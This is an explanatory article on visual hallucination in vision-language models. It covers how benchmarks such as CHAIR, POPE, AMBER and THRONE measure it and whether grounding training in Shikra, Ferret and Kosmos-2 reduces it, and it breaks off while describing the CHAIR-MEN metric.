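# Reducing visual hallucination in vision-language models through grounding instruction tuning and multimodal RLHF

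## What visual hallucination is and how it is measured

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Given an image and a question or instruction, it answers in text. A visual hallucination is a statement in that answer that the image does not support, such as one mentioning an object that is not there or giving the wrong colour, count, position or relation.

The problem is older than today's chat assistants. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a photo of a woman talking on a cell phone. A strong captioning system of the time added that she was sitting on a bench, although the photo showed no bench. Such errors are hard to catch because they are plausible, and a blind user who relies on the description cannot catch them.

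Most research on hallucination deals with objects that a model mentions but the image doesn't contain, because a program can check those against a list of what is in the image. Other errors are at least as common. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to correct the wrong passages in one model's answers to about 1,400 prompts. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, so a measure that counts only objects would have missed more than half of them. Positions accounted for 20.3% and numbers for 16.5%, with smaller shares for attributes, actions and miscellaneous errors.

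### How a vision-language model works

Most open models share a three-part design: an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The standard illustration is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built from parts that already existed. The image encoder is CLIP, a network that turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, here written Z. The projector is a single matrix W that converts these into vectors of the size the language model uses for words:

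H = W · Z

The language model, an open chat model named Vicuna, then receives the vectors H as if they were words, along with the user's question. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how later designs often replace the matrix with a small neural network, but the steps are the same.

The language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the image, the question and the preceding tokens. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the image has much influence on the next token. If the preceding words already make "table" likely, the model can produce "table" with little or no support from the image.

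Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only W, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, so that the language model could use the projected vectors as input. They then updated both W and the language model through instruction tuning, which is supervised training to reproduce good answers to instructions. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so no later step could recover a detail that CLIP had failed to encode.

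A language model with no access to the images wrote the answers for the second stage. Liu and colleagues took photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object. They gave a text-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4 or ChatGPT the human captions for each photograph and the coordinates of boxes around the objects, and had it write conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions as if it were looking at the picture. This produced 158,000 samples. Several other early models trained on similar data.

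### Why models name what is usually there

One cause is co-occurrence in the training data. Objects that often appear together there also appear together in the answers, whether or not the image contains both. Rohrbach and colleagues found that furniture made up 20 to 50% of the hallucinated objects in the captioning systems they examined, and that the dining table was the most frequent in all but one system. The word "sitting" or "top" often came shortly before it. The systems also hallucinated laptops in images of cats and chairs in images of dogs.

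To see where such errors came from, they built two reference predictors. One predicted objects from the image alone, and the other predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. They then removed parts of one captioning system step by step and compared each version's errors with those of both predictors. The versions that hallucinated more made errors like those of the text-only predictor, while the versions that hallucinated less made errors like those of the image-only predictor. For example, one system added a fork to its caption for an image of a plate of broccoli. "Fork" was the text-only predictor's first choice for that position, and the image-only predictor did not list it.

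Those were small networks that wrote captions of about nine words, but the pattern carried over to vision-language models built on large language models. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that in four of these models, on average, 42 to 55% of the hallucinated objects in an image belonged to the ten most frequent of COCO's 80 categories. In images that contained a dining table, 56 to 66% were among the ten objects that most often appear with one. These are correlations, and a model that mentions common objects more often will also be wrong about them more often, but they fit the 2018 experiment well.

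A second possible cause is machine-written instruction data. Li and colleagues suggested that GPT-written answers contain invented details, which the model then learns to imitate. They based this on InstructBLIP, which was trained on shorter answers from many public datasets and hallucinated least of the five models they tested. The comparison is weak, because InstructBLIP's captions averaged about eight words and LLaVA's 64 to 91, and a shorter caption has less room for errors. Yu and colleagues also blamed GPT-written data, along with noisy text from the web.

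In *HallE-Control*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023) inspected the GPT-written data and traced the problem to the COCO labels that the prompt required GPT-4 to include. Some of these labels referred to objects so small, blurred or hidden that human observers struggled to find them. GPT-4 had not added any absent objects itself.

This shifts suspicion from false training answers to true ones that the model cannot check against the image. If a training answer mentions a cup but the encoder's output contains no information about it, the model can reduce its training error only by learning which other words appear with "cup". Zhai and colleagues argued that the model later uses such associations on new images to fill in details that the encoder did not supply. Yu and colleagues pointed to a related fault in some training pipelines, where random cropping, routinely used to vary the images, can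 remove an object that the text still mentions.

Zhai and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the image resolution, with descriptions of about the same length throughout. The share of descriptions containing at least one absent object was 79% at 112 pixels, 74% at 224 and 64% at 336. With only 100 test images, the drop from 79% to 74% could be chance, and the 336-pixel run used a different version of the encoder, but the rate fell as resolution rose, as the explanation predicts. LLaVA's rate was 82% with both a 7-billion-parameter and a 33-billion-parameter language model.

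### Two remedies

Grounding means tying a word or claim to the part of the image that supports it. Grounding instruction tuning uses ordinary supervised training but adds object lists, box coordinates, or features of image regions to the data. For example, a training answer might follow the word "dog" with four numbers that mark a box around the dog, or begin with a list of objects that are present and absent. The hope is that a model trained to locate the objects it names will name fewer objects that aren't in the image. Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, considered the idea intuitive but the evidence for it weak, because it came mainly from yes/no questions about objects.

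The other remedy, multimodal RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), also teaches the model which answers are worse. Instruction tuning shows it only good answers, and Yu and colleagues argued that a model cannot learn the boundary between acceptable answers and hallucinations this way. In multimodal RLHF, the model writes answers, people judge them, and training makes the preferred answers more likely and the others less likely. Later variants take the judgements from AI labellers or from automatic rules that compare an answer with the image's annotations. Some systems train a separate reward model to score answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

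Grounding instruction tuning and multimodal RLHF can both lower a hallucination score in an undesirable way, by making the model say less. Only some measures show when this has happened.

### Counting absent objects: CHAIR and coverage

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), the most common measure for free-form descriptions. A program converts plurals in the description to singulars and uses a list of synonyms to map words to COCO's 80 object categories, so that "player" counts as a person. Special rules keep "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The program then compares the result with the objects known to be in the image from COCO's object labels and from captions that people wrote for it. It uses both sources because people call a coffee table a "table" even though COCO does not label it as a dining table, and because their captions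 leave out many objects that the labels include.

CHAIR comes in two versions:

CHAIR_i = absent objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = descriptions with at least one absent object ÷ all descriptions

Lower is better for both. Zhai and colleagues added a third quantity, for which higher is better:

coverage = annotated objects mentioned ÷ all annotated objects

In an invented example, a photograph of a kitchen has eight annotated objects: a person, a dining table, a chair, a bowl, a cup, a spoon, an oven and a refrigerator. A model writes, "A woman sits on a chair at a table that holds a bowl and a vase." The sentence names five objects, but the vase is not in the photograph, so CHAIR_i is 1/5, or 20%. CHAIR_s is 100% because the description contains an absent object, and a single description can only score 0 or 100%. The description mentions four of the eight annotated objects,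 so coverage is 4/8, or 50%.

If the model writes only "A woman sits at a table," both objects are real, so CHAIR_i and CHAIR_s drop to zero, while coverage drops to 2/8, or 25%. Two further cases are a description that leaves out only the vase and a long one that names seven of the eight real objects along with a vase and a knife.

| Description | Objects named | Absent | CHAIR_i | CHAIR_s | Coverage |
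|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 1 | 20% | 100% | 50% |
| Short | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Original without the vase | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Long | 9 | 2 | 22% | 100% | 87.5% |

CHAIR alone rates the short description and the corrected one equally. Coverage is needed to tell whether a model has stopped inventing objects or is just describing less. The long description shows a weakness of CHAIR_s, which rates a description with one error as badly as a description with two. Longer descriptions are also more likely to contain at least one error.

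Output length can greatly affect CHAIR scores. In the results Zhai and colleagues reported, InstructBLIP had a CHAIR_i of only 1.7% and a CHAIR_s of 1.4%, but its outputs averaged 2.3 words and named 0.8 objects. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA named 7.6 objects on average and scored 18.4% and 60.6%. Zhai and colleagues then had all the models write detailed descriptions of about 100 words, using different images and GPT-4 in place of the synonym list. InstructBLIP's scores rose to 22.3% and 72%, about the same as the other models' scores.

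Small changes in the prompt's wording also affect CHAIR scores. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption" of the same images, its CHAIR_i rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. CHAIR scores from two papers are comparable only if the prompt and the maximum length match. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, uses a prompt for a detailed description and caps the response at 512 tokens.

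CHAIR's rules, which date from a time of one-sentence captions, also misclassify some phrases. In *THRONE*, Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) noted that CHAIR counts the "seat" in "toilet seat" as a chair. In another of their examples, a model wrote that a fruit stand looked inviting to shoppers, and CHAIR recorded a hallucinated person, although the sentence did not claim that any shopper was in the picture. The choice of images is another weakness, as Geigle and colleagues pointed out. COCO is part of the training data of most vision-language models, so scores on it probably understate how much these models hallucinate on unfamiliar photographs.

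### Object HalBench and AMBER

Two widely used tests build on CHAIR. In the form Yu and colleagues used, Object HalBench uses eight different prompts to elicit detailed descriptions of COCO images, which evens out the effect of wording. Its response-level rate, which corresponds to CHAIR_s, is the share of responses that contain a hallucinated object. Its mention-level rate, which corresponds to CHAIR_i, is the share of object mentions that are hallucinated. In their 2023 comparison, the original LLaVA had a response-level rate of 63.0% and a mention-level rate of 29.5%, compared with 13.6% and 7.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4V. The test has no coverage score, so a low rate doesn't show whether the descriptions have kept their content.

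Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, collected 1,004 new images from sources that they expected to lie outside the models' training data. Annotators listed all visible objects, including background such as the floor, and also objects that are absent but that a model might well imagine. For free descriptions AMBER reports four numbers:

- CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are absent, calculated for each description and then averaged
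- Cover, which is coverage
- Hal, the share of descriptions with any absent object
- Cog, the share of mentioned objects that come from the list of tempting absent ones

The program discards every noun that is not on AMBER's own object list, so an invented object of an unlisted kind goes uncounted.

The first results show why one metric is not enough. GPT-4V hallucinated a smaller share of the objects it mentioned than Alibaba's Qwen-VL did (a CHAIR of 4.6% against 5.5%), but a larger share of its descriptions contained a hallucination (a Hal of 30.7% against 23.6%). This is probably because GPT-4V described more, mentioning 67.1% of the annotated objects while Qwen-VL mentioned 49.4%.

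AMBER also contains yes/no questions about objects, attributes and relations, such as whether there is "direct contact between" two objects. Most of the models did far better on questions about whether objects exist than on those about attributes or relations. All of these questions can be scored without an outside judge. Tests of open answers that go beyond object lists, such as MMHal-Bench, need GPT-4 or people to grade the answers.

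### POPE: asking instead of reading

Li and colleagues concluded from CHAIR's instability that it would be better not to parse descriptions at all. Their alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), asks the model directly: "Is there a chair in the image?" The usual version takes 500 COCO images and puts six questions to each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. There are three ways of choosing the absent ones:

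- Random questions draw on any category that the image lacks.
- Popular questions use the categories that are most frequent in the whole collection.
- Adversarial questions use the categories that most often accompany the objects actually in the picture.

For the kitchen photograph, these might be a giraffe, a car and a fork. All three sets have the same questions about present objects, and each set has 3,000 questions in total.

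The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of present objects that receive a "yes"). A model that answers "yes" to every question still gets an F1 of 66.7, because its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%. LLaVA came close to this in Li and colleagues' tests, answering "yes" to 95 to 99% of the questions and scoring between 67.0 and 68.7. InstructBLIP was much better at telling present objects from absent ones. Its scores fell in the expected order, from 89.3 on random questions to 83.5 on popular and 78.5 on adversarial ones, which supports the co-occurrence account of hallucination.

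POPE is much less sensitive to prompt wording than CHAIR. LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.78 points across four wordings of the POPE question, while its CHAIR_i had a standard deviation of 3.22 across four wordings of the caption request. This stability matters little if a model's answers to POPE's questions do not reflect what it would write unprompted. Li and colleagues checked this and found that, of 1,303 objects whose presence InstructBLIP denied, none appeared in its captions. For MiniGPT-4, the figure was 5 of 1,445. These results are reassuring but limited, because a model with short captions mentions few objects of any kind, and agreement within one model does not guarantee that POPE will rank different models correctly.

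Zhai and colleagues found that Shikra, a model trained to tie words to box coordinates, had the best F1 of four models on the popular and adversarial questions. But it also had the highest hallucination rates when the four models wrote detailed descriptions of similar length.

### How far the measures agree

Kaul and colleagues made this comparison on a larger scale. Their benchmark, THRONE, collects free-form descriptions of 5,000 COCO images and replaces CHAIR's word matching with language models that read each description. For each of the 80 categories, three small models each answer three versions of the question of whether the text implies that such an object is in the image. THRONE excludes any case in which the nine answers disagree. The main score again combines precision and recall, but gives more weight to precision because invented objects lower it.

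They ran eleven models through both tests, all with language models of about 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the POPE and THRONE scores was 0.2, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With eleven models, a correlation must reach roughly 0.6 to differ significantly from zero by the usual test. The result therefore does not show that the two scores are unrelated, and it gives little support to the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that they are "often anti-correlated". It does show that a good POPE score does not reliably indicate faithful descriptions. For example, from LLaVA-1.3 to LLaVA-1.5 the POPE score rose from 73.0 to 86.1, while the THRONE score fell from 76.5 to 66.8.

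Kaul and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was POPE's selection of questions, which covers at most 15% of the possible image and category pairs. They tested this with POPE-C, a complete version that asks about all 80 categories in every image. LLaVA-1.5's score dropped from 86.1 on POPE to 69.7 on POPE-C, and LLaVA-1.3's dropped from 73.0 to 14.3. The correlation with THRONE rose only to 0.4.

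Much of that drop occurs because POPE-C asks about a larger share of absent objects, not because models fail more often per question. Suppose a model recognises every object that is present and wrongly says "yes" to one absent object in ten. On six questions, half of them about present objects, it gives three correct "yes" answers and on average 0.3 false ones, for a precision of 91%. On all 80 questions, for an image with four of the categories, it gives four correct "yes" answers and on average 7.6 false ones, so precision falls to 34% at the same error rate. Unlike POPE, POPE-C does show how many false objects a modest error rate produces when nearly everything one could ask about is absent, as is also the case when a model writes a description.

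The same researchers checked the reliability of the judging by hand on 165 descriptions. Two thirds of these were cases in which CHAIR and THRONE disagreed, so they weighted the results to match the full set. They estimated that 8.8% of CHAIR's judgements and 4.3% of THRONE's were wrong. The error rate was 2.5% where the two methods agreed, but where they disagreed it was 23.3% for CHAIR and 8.0% for THRONE. The sample is small and the researchers were evaluating their own benchmark, but the CHAIR errors they describe are easy to recognise, such as the shoppers at the fruit stand. Many of THRONE's errors came from COCO's definitions, which count a computer monitor as a TV. An error rate near 9% in the judging is a reason for caution when a paper reports an improvement of one or two points in CHAIR_i.

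POPE needs no such judging, but it depends on COCO's labels. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel POPE's 500 images. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, COCO's annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous, mostly because of barely visible objects, such as people in the background.

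Most of the label errors are on questions labelled "yes", so they favoured models that say "yes" readily. InternVL2.5-26B ranked first of 17 models on the old labels but tenth on the corrected ones, which exclude the ambiguous questions. Ovis2-4B moved from third to first, and its recall rose from 86.3% to 95.3%. This means that the old labels had counted many of its refusals to confirm absent or not clearly present objects as misses.

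The old scores of all 17 models were within five points of one another, so label errors of this size were enough to change their ranking. The test remains easy even with correct labels. Neuhaus and Hein noted that many models now get more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions right, and they recommended adding tests with more difficult absent objects. Some later work uses their labels, including *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026). The correction covers only the COCO part of POPE, whose full version has 27,000 questions drawn from three image collections.

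## Shikra and Ferret: training models to link words to image regions

A model can describe an image fluently without being able to locate anything in it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Shikra* by testing the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. They divided each of 2,400 images into quarters and asked the model which quarter contained a named object, using only objects that lay entirely within one quarter. LLaVA was right 25.96% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

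The Shikra model accepts image regions as part of a question and marks regions in its answers. Two other models from 2023 do the same: Kosmos-2, from Microsoft, and Ferret, from Apple and Columbia University. The three differ mainly in how they represent a region.

### Writing a box as text

A hypothetical photograph, 800 pixels wide and 600 high, is paired with the sentence "A dog lies on a sofa." A box around the dog spans pixels 96 to 464 from left to right and 240 to 540 from top to bottom.

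Shikra represents the box in ordinary digits. Dividing the horizontal positions by the width and the vertical ones by the height gives four numbers between 0 and 1, in the order left, top, right, bottom:

A dog [0.120, 0.400, 0.580, 0.900] lies on a sofa.

The language model reads and writes these numbers like any other text. A user can include the same box in a question, or only its centre, [0.350, 0.650]. The rest of the design is not new, and like LLaVA, Shikra has a frozen CLIP encoder, a single projection layer and Vicuna as its language model.

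*Kosmos-2* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead added 1,024 location tokens to the vocabulary, one for each cell of a 32-by-32 grid laid over the image. Two tokens define a box by giving the cells that contain its top-left and bottom-right corners. If the cells are numbered row by row from zero, the dog's box becomes tokens 387 (12 × 32 + 3) and 914 (28 × 32 + 18). These follow the words "A dog" in the text, and other special tokens mark where the phrase and the box begin and end.

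The grid makes boxes less precise. Kosmos-2 converts a location token back into the centre of its cell, which moves the left edge of the dog's box from pixel 96 to about pixel 88. This hardly matters for an object as large as the dog, but both corners of a very small object's box can fall in the same cell, which shrinks the box to a point.

To compare the two notations, Chen and colleagues trained two small-scale versions of Shikra only on data with boxes. The version that used digits located objects more accurately on all eight test sets, by 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points. However, a box written in digits takes many more tokens, so answers that list dozens of objects become long.

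### Adding features from inside the region

Coordinates alone can be ambiguous. If a dog lies on a blanket that fills almost the same rectangle, a box does not show which of the two the user means. *Ferret* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore combines the coordinates with image features taken from inside the region, which the user can mark with a point, box, scribble or outline.

Ferret divides each side of the image into 1,000 steps, so the dog in a user's question becomes "a dog [120, 400, 580, 900]", followed by a placeholder. Before the language model reads the question, Ferret replaces the placeholder with a vector f:

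f = s(M, Z)

Z is the grid of feature vectors from CLIP. M is a mask with the value 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, so it can follow any shape. The function s is a small trained network, which works in five steps:

1. It picks 512 random points inside the region and gives each a feature vector by interpolating between the nearest cells of the grid.
2. It keeps 128 of these points, choosing them far apart so that they still cover the region.
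3. For each point it keeps, it finds the 24 nearest of the 512 points and combines their features and positions with the point's own.
4. It merges the 24 results into one vector by taking the largest value at each position.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to get from 128 points to 32, joins the 32 vectors end to end, and projects the result to the size that the language model uses for words.

Steps 3 and 4 correspond to two formulas:

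h_ik = σ([θ([Z(x_ik) − Z(x_i); C(x_ik) − C(x_i)]); Z(x_i); C(x_i)])

h_i = max over k of h_ik

Here x_i is a point the network keeps, and x_ik is its k-th neighbour. Z(x) is the features at point x, and C(x) is its coordinates. Semicolons denote concatenation, and θ and σ are trained linear layers.

The elaborate design improves accuracy modestly. Haoxuan You and colleagues tested Ferret by marking an object with a box and asking which of two categories it belonged to. Ferret was right 79.4% of the time with this network and 77.2% with a simpler one that averages the features of all the points.

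Ferret uses these features only for regions in its input. In its answers, it writes plain coordinates, as Shikra does, and does not sample the image inside the boxes it writes.

### The training tasks and data

All three models learn through ordinary next-token prediction, with coordinates or location tokens as part of the text. The dog and its box can serve in three kinds of exercise:

- **Finding the box for a phrase.** The instruction asks where the dog is, and the answer is the box.
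- **Describing a given box.** The instruction contains the box, and the answer is "a dog on a sofa". In a stricter version, the description must fit no other region of the image.
- **Captioning with boxes.** The instruction asks for a description with locations, and the answer gives a box after each object it mentions.

Most of Shikra's training data for these tasks came from existing datasets in which people had matched words to image regions. For captions with boxes, Chen and colleagues used Flickr30k Entities, which has about 32,000 photographs with five captions each and boxes for the objects the captions mention. They also gave GPT-4 these captions and boxes, without the images, and had it write 5,922 questions and answers that contain coordinates. GPT-4 also rephrased the instruction for each task in hundreds of ways so that Shikra would not depend on fixed wording.

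Peng and colleagues automated the matching and applied it to captions from the web. A program extracted the noun phrases from each caption, and an object detector searched the image for them. They kept boxes with a detector confidence above 0.65 and discarded only the captions that had no such box. This left about 91 million images with 137 million boxes, far more than people could have drawn by hand, but the boxes include the detector's mistakes.

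Ferret's training set has about 1.1 million samples from a mixture of sources:

| Type of data | Samples | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Single objects | 678,000 | Visual Genome, Objects365, RefCOCO and Flickr30k Entities |
| Relations between objects, descriptions of regions | 177,000 | Visual Genome |
| LLaVA's instruction data with boxes added | 158,000 | Boxes from an object detector |
| Conversations about regions | 34,000 | Written by ChatGPT, revised by GPT-4 |
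| Questions that test for absent things | 95,000 | Objects365 and Flickr30k |

### Ferret's hard negatives

In the usual box-finding data, the phrase always describes something in the image, so a model trained only on such data never sees a case where the right response is that there is nothing to find. The 95,000 questions in the last row of the table supply such cases. You et al. balanced present and absent things and chose the absent ones in two ways.

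For images from Objects365, a dataset with labelled objects, they picked a random category that the image did not contain. For images from Flickr30k, they gave ChatGPT or GPT-4 the things mentioned in an image's five captions and asked for the most misleading replacement for each, such as "woman" for "man", "yellow" for "blue" or "three" for "two". The instructions ruled out replacements that could still be true. For example, "people" could not become "women", and numbers could only go up, presumably because a picture of three dogs also contains two.

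The answers can also name and locate an object that is in the image. In an example from the slides of You and colleagues, the question is whether there is a cat in the image, and the answer is "No, but there is a dog", followed by the dog's box.

The replacements are not fully reliable. The language model was given only the captions, so it could propose a woman who was visible in the background but not mentioned in any caption. The training data would then contain the wrong answer, that she was not there.

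### Results on POPE

Shikra and Ferret both did well on POPE's yes/no questions about objects. Chen and colleagues tested Shikra and copied the other models' scores from Li and colleagues. Some of the copied scores differ by a point or two from those given earlier, probably because Li and colleagues later revised their scores. The Ferret paper then added Ferret to the comparison. Precision and recall in this table are for the adversarial questions.

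| Model | F1, random | F1, popular | F1, adversarial | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferret | 89.8 | 84.2 | 82.0 | 83.6 | 80.5 |
| Shikra | 86.2 | 83.2 | 82.5 | 85.6 | 79.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 89.3 | 84.7 | 77.3 | 65.1 | 95.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 80.2 | 73.0 | 70.4 | 61.2 | 82.9 |
| LLaVA | 66.6 | 66.4 | 66.3 | 49.9 | 99.1 |

Shikra and Ferret, both trained on regions, scored far above LLaVA, but they clearly beat InstructBLIP only on the adversarial questions. The precision and recall figures imply that Shikra said "yes" to about 13% of the absent objects in those questions, Ferret to 16% and InstructBLIP to 51%. But Shikra and Ferret also missed about 20% of the objects that were present, while InstructBLIP missed 5%. Part of their advantage may therefore come from saying "no" more readily rather than from recognising objects better. Some of the misses may also be errors in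 POPE's labels, which Neuhaus and Hein found to favour models that readily say "yes".

The Shikra and Ferret papers did not count invented objects in free descriptions, and the Kosmos-2 paper reported no hallucination test. The closest test in the Ferret paper had GPT-4 rate detailed descriptions by comparing them with a written account of the scene. LLaVA scored 68.3, Kosmos-2 63.4, Shikra 70.7 and the larger version of Ferret 80.9. These ratings reflect general quality as well as accuracy. Of the three models trained on regions, Shikra and Ferret scored higher than LLaVA, but Kosmos-2 scored lower. Shikra hallucinated the most in Zhai and colleagues' comparison of long descriptions.

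### What else could explain the scores

Region data was only one of the differences between these models. Practice with short questions could also explain the gap to LLaVA, whose instruction data had longer answers. Geigle and colleagues noted that their models did not follow POPE's instructions unless the training data included short questions about images. Shikra's data included VQAv2, a large set of such questions. Ferret's did not, but its hard negatives used the wording "Is there a ... in the image?", which is almost the same as POPE's. LLaVA's tendency to answer "yes" to almost everything may therefore have little to do with how well it can locate objects.

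Haoxuan You and colleagues credited both the spatial data and the hard negatives for Ferret's POPE scores, but they did not measure each one's contribution by training a version without it. Shikra, which had neither Ferret's hard negatives nor its region features, did slightly better on POPE's adversarial questions. This doesn't show that the additions were useless, since the two models also differ in other ways, including image resolution. Shikra's encoder takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and Ferret's takes 336 by 336, and Zhai and colleagues found less hallucination at higher resolution. The successor model in *Ferret-v2* (2024) accepts still larger images and is much better than Ferret at locating objects.

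The image encoder can affect hallucination even when nothing else changes. *EAGLE* (Villa, León Alcázar and colleagues, 2025) retrained only the encoder, using about 944,000 images with outlined objects. The training averaged the encoder's output vectors inside each outline and matched the result to the text vector for the object's name. The new encoder was then put into six finished vision-language models without further training. Scores improved by a relative 11.2% on one benchmark and 6.3% on another. A difference in hallucination between two models with different encoders therefore need not come from their instruction data. Shikra and Ferret both kept their encoders frozen, and the *EAGLE* result suggests that region data may also help earlier, when the encoder is trained.

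Three experiments in these papers did vary the region data or the use of positions while keeping much else the same, but none of them measured hallucination directly:

- You and colleagues trained Ferret without the box-finding data, and its accuracy at recognising the object in a given box fell from 79.4% to 75.6%. Without the data on describing regions, its accuracy at finding boxes fell only from 80.4% to 79.8%. The two tasks support each other, but these scores concern only work with regions.
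- Peng and colleagues compared Kosmos-2 with its predecessor Kosmos-1, which has the same architecture but had no region data. The score for captions rose from 65.2 to 66.7 and the score for answering questions fell from 46.7 to 45.6. Kosmos-2 started from Kosmos-1's weights and trained for longer, so even these small changes may have another cause.
- Chen and colleagues trained three small-scale versions of Shikra on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions about them. The version that gave only an answer was right 88.1% of the time. Writing out its reasoning first lowered this to 80.7%, but adding the centre point of each object to the reasoning raised it to 94.0%.

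Chen and colleagues took the CLEVR result as a sign that training with positions suppresses hallucination. This is plausible, but they counted correct final answers, not false statements in the reasoning, and artificial scenes are much simpler than photographs. The experiment is still good evidence that pointing before answering can improve the answer.

### Why pointing might prevent invention, and why it might not

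Geigle and colleagues gave the intuitive argument for grounding before testing it. A model can write an acceptable caption from the gist of an image, but it needs finer detail to find the box for a particular phrase, so training on regions should teach it to rely more on the image. A model that has to give each object's location should also avoid naming objects it cannot find.

The first half of this argument is reasonable, since LLaVA could not even choose the right quarter of an image. The second half assumes that a model cannot produce a box for an object that isn't there, but nothing in the design of these models prevents them from doing so. A box is a string of tokens, which the language model predicts from the image and the preceding words, like the rest of the answer. It can learn where cushions usually are on a sofa, just as it learns that sofas usually have cushions. After describing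 the dog, it could add "a cushion [0.640, 0.450, 0.780, 0.620]" whether or not the photograph shows one.

The word order makes this more likely. In all three models the box comes after the object's name, so by the time the model writes the coordinates, it has already written "a cushion" and cannot delete it. In the CLEVR experiment, by contrast, the points came before the final answer and could influence it.

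The training data also includes many objects without locations. The detectors that supplied boxes for Kosmos-2's captions and LLaVA's conversations did not find every object, and the nouns without boxes stayed in the text. A model trained on such data can therefore mention a cushion and leave out the box.

A box can fail as a check on a model's answer, as in a Shikra answer that You and colleagues printed for comparison. The picture shows a man having a meal. Shikra correctly marked the man, the table and the plate, but then added that he was possibly staring at a person in the restaurant, and the box it gave for this person was around the man himself.

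Ferret's scores also suggest that boxes are less reliable when a model chooses its own words. When the test supplied a phrase from a Flickr30k caption, the larger Ferret found the right box 84.8% of the time. A box counted as right if its overlap with the correct box was more than half of the area the two covered together. When Ferret wrote its own captions for the same collection, its boxes had an F1 of only 38.0, even though this score considers only object words that were correct. The two scores follow different rules, so the gap does not measure an exact decline, but the first score does not show that boxes in free descriptions are equally good.

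Geigle and colleagues read through captions in which the model had to give bounding boxes and found that this requirement mostly did not stop it from mentioning objects that were not in the image. They also trained otherwise identical models with and without region data, which separates the effect of that data from other differences between models.

Boxes can still be used to check the model's answer. A person who sees a box around an empty part of the sofa knows that the cushion is invented. Another program could make the same check, and a blind user would need one.

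### Region data in later models

Papers after Ferret continued to claim that region training reduces hallucination. *GROUNDHOG* (2024) describes a model that links phrases to the exact outlines of objects instead of boxes, and reports significantly less object hallucination. By that year, according to Geigle and colleagues, nearly all vision-language models had box-finding tasks in their training data, usually alongside captions and ordinary questions.

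*FINER* (2026) reports that models still often fail to answer "no" to questions about absent things. It treats POPE as a coarse test because POPE asks about one object at a time. FINER's questions can combine an object, several correct attributes and a single false detail. For the dog on the sofa, a question might describe the dog's colour and size correctly and then ask whether it is lying under the sofa.

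## A controlled test of whether region training reduces hallucination

Shikra, Ferret and LLaVA differ in too many ways for their scores to show what region data contributes. Geigle and colleagues therefore trained sixteen models in four groups of four. The models in each group had the same components and training procedure and differed only in their region data. The researchers measured hallucination with POPE's yes/no questions and by counting invented objects in free captions. They concluded that region training has "little to no effect" on object hallucination.

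### The sixteen models

All the models combine a CLIP image encoder, which takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, with a projector and a language model. Three groups use different language models. One uses Vicuna with 7 billion parameters, another uses Meta's Llama-3 with 8 billion, and the third uses Microsoft's smaller Phi-3-mini. The fourth group also uses Vicuna but has a different projector, a resampler that condenses the whole image into 32 vectors.

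All sixteen models were trained on the same base mix of 593,000 examples: 400,000 short COCO captions, 23,000 long descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for LLaVA, and 170,000 yes/no questions from VQAv2. Training on such questions can raise a POPE score by itself. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), adding VQAv2 to the training data improved POPE by 6%, possibly because both use yes/no answers. Here every model was trained on the same questions, so they cannot explain any difference between the models.

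One model in each group had only the base mix. The others also had one or both of two kinds of region data:

- **Referring expressions:** 640,000 examples in which the model gives the box for a phrase or the phrase for a box.
- **Grounded captions:** 150,000 captions from Flickr30k Entities with coordinates after the objects they mention.

The region data was added to the base mix, so a model with both kinds trained on about 1.38 million examples, more than twice as many as the base model. If longer training alone reduced hallucination, the extra examples would have favoured the models with region data.

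Geigle and colleagues froze the language models and trained only adapters, which are small matrices added to the existing weights. Each model took two to four days to train on a single consumer graphics card.

### Counting invented objects outside COCO

COCO images are familiar to most vision-language models, so the researchers also tested on 5,386 images from Objects365, which has labels for 365 kinds of object. CHAIR's hand-made synonym list covers only COCO's 80 categories, and extending it would have taken a lot of manual work. They replaced it with a comparison of embeddings, which are vectors that a trained network assigns to phrases so that phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors. The new version, CHAIR-MEN, works in four steps:

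1. A program extracts the noun phrases from a caption.
2. A sentence encoder computes an embedding for each phrase and for the name of each object category.
3. The program compares the phrase with the categories that are present in the image. If the cosine similarity of the best match is above 0.73, the phrase counts as that object.
4. Otherwise the program compares the phrase with the absent categories. A best match above 0.78 counts as a hallucination, and the program ignores a phrase that matches nothing.

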